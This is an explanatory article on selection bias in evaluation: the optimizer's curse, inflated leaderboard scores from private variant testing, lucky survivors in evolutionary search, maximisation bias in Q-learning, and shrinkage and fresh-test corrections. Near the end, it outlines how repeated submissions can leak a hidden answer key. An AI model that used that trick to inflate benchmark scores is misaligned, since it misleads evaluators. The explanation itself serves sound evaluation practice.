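| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for choosing the highest score. A 95% interval misses a checkpoint's true accuracy 5% of the time if the checkpoint was picked in advance, but 40% of the time if it was picked because it scored highest of twenty.

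If the developer tests the winner again on new questions, its score will fall back to 70% on average, even though the checkpoint hasn't got worse and the new questions aren't harder. This is called regression to the mean. The worst of the twenty would rise by 3.7 points on average for the same reason.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that a client who always follows such advice should expect the recommended projects to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

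Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

estimate(pick) − truth(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − truth(best) ≥ estimate(best) − truth(best)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than the best, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side, which is the client's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or follow a bell curve, or the options to be equally good.

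The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. With three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, the pick's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, and the pick is the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard errors, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A mistake in their original simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

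The overestimate is also smaller when the scores share errors. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, an easy set of questions raises every score without favoring any checkpoint. When each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average overestimate for the best of twenty checkpoints falls from 3.7 points to 2.6.

### Checkpoints, settings and seeds

Checkpoints from late in a training run often differ by little more than noise. Heineman and colleagues, for example, found that 30 such checkpoints scored within 1.7 points of each other on ARC-Challenge. If the model was no longer improving, reporting the best of the 30 scores would have overstated the typical one by about half that range, or 0.85 points. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints avoids having to choose one, and Heineman and colleagues found that it also made small models better predictors of large ones.

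Developers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, in the same way. Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings for a new method but runs the standard method only once. If all the runs are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the new method will appear 3.7 points better on average. Giving both methods the same number of tries removes this advantage, though both scores will then be too high.

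In a hyperparameter search, some of the luck can come from the training seed, as it did with Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models. A setting that wins because of a good seed may have produced a model that really is better, and a new test will confirm it. But anyone who trains again with that setting gets a new seed and loses the advantage. A developer therefore needs new questions to check the model before releasing it, and new training runs to check the setting before recommending it.

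### Leaderboards and private testing

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse to public leaderboards. Among models of equal quality, luck inflates the scores of those near the top and deflates the scores of those near the bottom. The paper proposes that leaderboards publish corrected scores and a table of how often each model takes each rank when the results are resampled. Models that often swap places would share a tier.

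The paper also notes that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Luck alone can produce new records, but if 100 equally good models took a test one after another, the top score would rise only about four times on average after the first result. Most of the 13 rises therefore probably reflect real progress, although each record-holder's score is still likely to be somewhat too high.

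The problem is harder to see when a company tests many models and publishes only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They found that some companies could test several variants privately without having to publish every result. Meta tested 27 variants in the three months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

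Two identical copies of one model, submitted to show the effect of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each. If these are 95% margins, the 17-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues' own simulation suggests a larger gain, but the paper gives conflicting figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width determines the result, and that Singh and colleagues chose this width arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, reports that 50 simulated identical submissions produced negligible differences, an order of magnitude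 smaller than claimed. Differences that small would require far more votes per variant than the two identical copies had.

LMArena, which runs the site, also argues that new votes soon remove the bias. This is true of the bias that comes from luck. If the published variant collects nine new votes for every old one, the 22 points shrink to about 2. But new votes don't remove real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. Some of that gap is probably real, so a company that can try both versions gains a lasting advantage over one that submits a single model. Users benefit only if the company releases the winning variant, which Singh and colleagues note is not guaranteed.

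They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The best of three identical variants overestimates the true score by 0.85 standard errors on average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. But a limit on simultaneous tests does little if the company can submit another three variants the next month. Publishing every score is the more important reform because it would show readers how many attempts the company made.

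### Lucky survivors in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search improves programs, prompts or other designs over many generations. It scores a set of candidates, keeps the highest scorers, makes altered copies of them and repeats. When scores are noisy, lucky candidates survive along with good ones. If the search never retests its survivors, the lucky ones' inflated scores can keep better candidates from replacing them.

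Suppose the first 200 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and the search scores each once, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 75.5%. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 72% is better than any of them, but it will beat that score only about one time in twenty. If the search instead gives the top scorer and the new candidate a fresh test each, the new candidate scores higher 76% of the time.

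Fresh tests take computation and still lead to errors, since a challenger that is 2 points worse would win 24% of the time. But these errors don't last, because a wrongly promoted candidate is tested again in the next comparison. If the search stores scores instead, a lucky score stays high until an even luckier one replaces it.

### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

Some learning agents make this mistake at every step of training. Q-learning, a classic reinforcement-learning method, estimates the value of each action in each state. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards

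r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The agent thus picks the action with the highest estimate and then learns from that same estimate, luck included. Researchers call the resulting overestimate maximisation bias.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a safe reward of 1. The second leads to ten copies of the earlier one-in-ten gamble for 5, each worth 0.5. After ten tries of each gamble, the highest of the ten averages is about 1.30. If the agent uses that maximum as the value of the second door, it will tend to choose the gambles.

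The error then spreads to earlier states, whose estimates depend on the inflated value. It can also compound when an action leads back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.95, an overestimate that recurs at every step can accumulate to 19 times its own size.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated this with roulette. The agent could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, which earned nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with one common step-size rule valued each bet at $22.63 to $22.67. With a better rule, it still valued each bet at over $9.50. The agent would have kept gambling forever, although stopping was the best choice.

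*ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound for a simple case. After n episodes with k actions and rewards of standard deviation σ, the overestimate is at least of the order of

σ√(k log k)/√n

The formula makes sense because each action gets about n/k tries, so its average has a standard error of σ√(k/n). Taking the maximum over k actions multiplies that error by roughly √(log k).

### What double estimators trade away

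Van Hasselt's remedy splits the experience into two halves, A and B, and estimates every action's value separately from each. The agent uses A's estimates to pick the best action and B's estimate to value it. A lucky streak in A can still affect which action the agent picks, but the choice doesn't depend on B's data, so B's estimate of the chosen action is unbiased. The agent also does the reverse, picking with B and valuing with A.

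However, the result is now too low whenever the agent might pick the wrong action. The table shows this for ten tries of each action. In the second row, a safe reward of 1 replaces one of the ten gambles, and ties go to the safe action.

| Actions behind the door | True value of the best | Single estimator, average | Double estimator, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten gambles | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
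| Nine gambles and a safe action | 1 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

With half the data, some gamble looks better than the safe action more than half the time. The double estimator then correctly values that gamble at 0.5, but the best available action is worth 1. Van Hasselt proves that this kind of estimate is never too high on average and is exactly right only if the agent always picks one of the truly best actions.

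Underestimates can also do harm. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that when the value estimates contain approximation errors, double Q-learning can have several stable solutions, some of them suboptimal. An agent may settle on a suboptimal one and stop improving.

Keeping the two estimators independent is hard in large neural networks. Double DQN, a popular version, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested it on 57 Atari games and found that it overestimated values in all but one, because the two copies make similar errors. They then trained two estimators with different degrees of sharing, using five seeds per game.

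| What the two estimators share | Score relative to Double DQN | Typical bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All layers except the last | +31% | Overestimates, but usually less than Double DQN |
| The early layers only | +32% | Often underestimates |
| No layers | +23% | Often underestimates |

The most independent estimators overestimated the least but also improved play the least. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each separate network its own half of the data, overestimation fell further, but performance dropped substantially. Estimators that share layers and data can learn more from the same experience, which in these games mattered more than removing the remaining bias.

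### How much of a lead to believe

A score can also be corrected without splitting the data, if something is known about how much the candidates really differ. Suppose true quality varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score has a standard error of 2. The variance of the scores is then 1² + 2² = 5, of which only 1 comes from quality. The best prediction of true quality from the score has a slope of

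Cov(quality, score)/Var(score) = 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5

so only a fifth of an observed lead should be believed. A checkpoint that scores 5 points above the average is probably about 1 point better than average. This is shrinkage, the same technique that Zeng and colleagues apply to baselines.

For the best of twenty such checkpoints, the average results are:

| Standard error | Share of the lead to believe | Observed lead of the winner over the average | True lead of the winner |
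| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4/5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

With a more precise test, the winner's observed lead shrinks but its true lead grows. Choosing the highest score is worthwhile even with the noisiest test, since the winner is still 0.8 points better than a checkpoint picked at random, though its observed lead is 4.2 points.

Shrinkage can change the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. A model that scores 6 points above average on a small test with a standard error of 4 is probably only 0.35 points better than average. A model that scores 2 points above average with a standard error of 1 is probably 1 point better, so it is the better choice.

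Smith and Winkler recommend this approach and show that it removes the expected disappointment. The shrunken estimate is the average true quality given all the scores, so choosing by those scores introduces no further bias. This holds only if the assumed spread of quality is right, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get that spread.

The developer can estimate the spread of quality by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, but with twenty checkpoints the result is very rough. The variance of the scores would be 5 give or take 1.6, which puts the variance of quality at 1 give or take 1.6. The developer could easily conclude that none of the lead is real, or that two fifths of it is. Assuming that quality follows a bell curve also means that a real breakthrough is treated as mostly luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*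 (Mudd, 2026) presents a method that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, so that an exceptional result can keep more of its lead. In simulations and in experiments at Meta, this method had less bias and more reliable intervals than existing ones, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Testing the winner again

Testing the chosen checkpoint once on new questions gives an unbiased score, however many checkpoints the developer compared, and requires no assumption about the spread. The new questions played no part in the choice, so luck on them averages zero for the winner, as it would for any other checkpoint.

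The developer has to report the new score alone. Averaging it equally with the old one leaves half the bias, so the best of twenty equal checkpoints would still look 1.9 points too good. Choosing again based on the new test also brings back bias. If the developer retests the top five checkpoints and reports the highest new score, that score is up to 2.3 points too high on average, though the second round does improve the choice.

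When new questions aren't available, the developer can choose a checkpoint on half of the test and score it on the other half. This works like a double estimator and has a similar drawback. Halving the questions raises the standard error from 2 points to 2.8, so with a true spread of 1 point, the winner's true lead over the average falls from 0.8 points to 0.6. Shrinkage avoids this loss by using every question for the choice, so it is a good way to decide which checkpoint to keep. For a published claim, a fresh test is better because readers don't have to trust an assumed spread.

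### Selecting again and again on the same test

One fresh test is enough for one selection, but training and evolutionary search select repeatedly. Suppose each round produces twenty altered copies of the current model, none truly better or worse than it. By chance, some changes suit the test's particular questions more than others, so the copies' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Keeping the highest-scoring copy raises the test score by about 0.9 points. The next round starts from that copy and adds another 0.9 points to its lucky gain. After ten rounds, the score has risen by about 9 points, but the true accuracy hasn't changed.

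Running the models again on the same questions doesn't help, because only the randomness in their responses changes. If every round uses new questions, a copy's fit to the old ones no longer counts, and the overestimate never exceeds the 0.9 points from a single round. A new test after the tenth round would also show the true accuracy, but luck would already have influenced which copies were selected in every round.

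A held-out test becomes less reliable in the same way if a developer keeps consulting it. Even when the answer key is hidden, the scores reveal a lot about it. On a test with 500 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and then take the majority answer to each question. The majority answers would score about 64% on that test, compared with about 56% for the best of the 100 random sets, but they would still score 50% on new questions.

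Organisers can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions, or by announcing only whether a submission beat the team's previous best by a clear margin. Both measures make a test last longer, but neither restores one that has been overused. How easily a developer can replace a test depends on the task. A program can write new arithmetic problems for every round of training, but good competition problems take people a long time to write, and developers have to wait for new events to get new forecasting questions.
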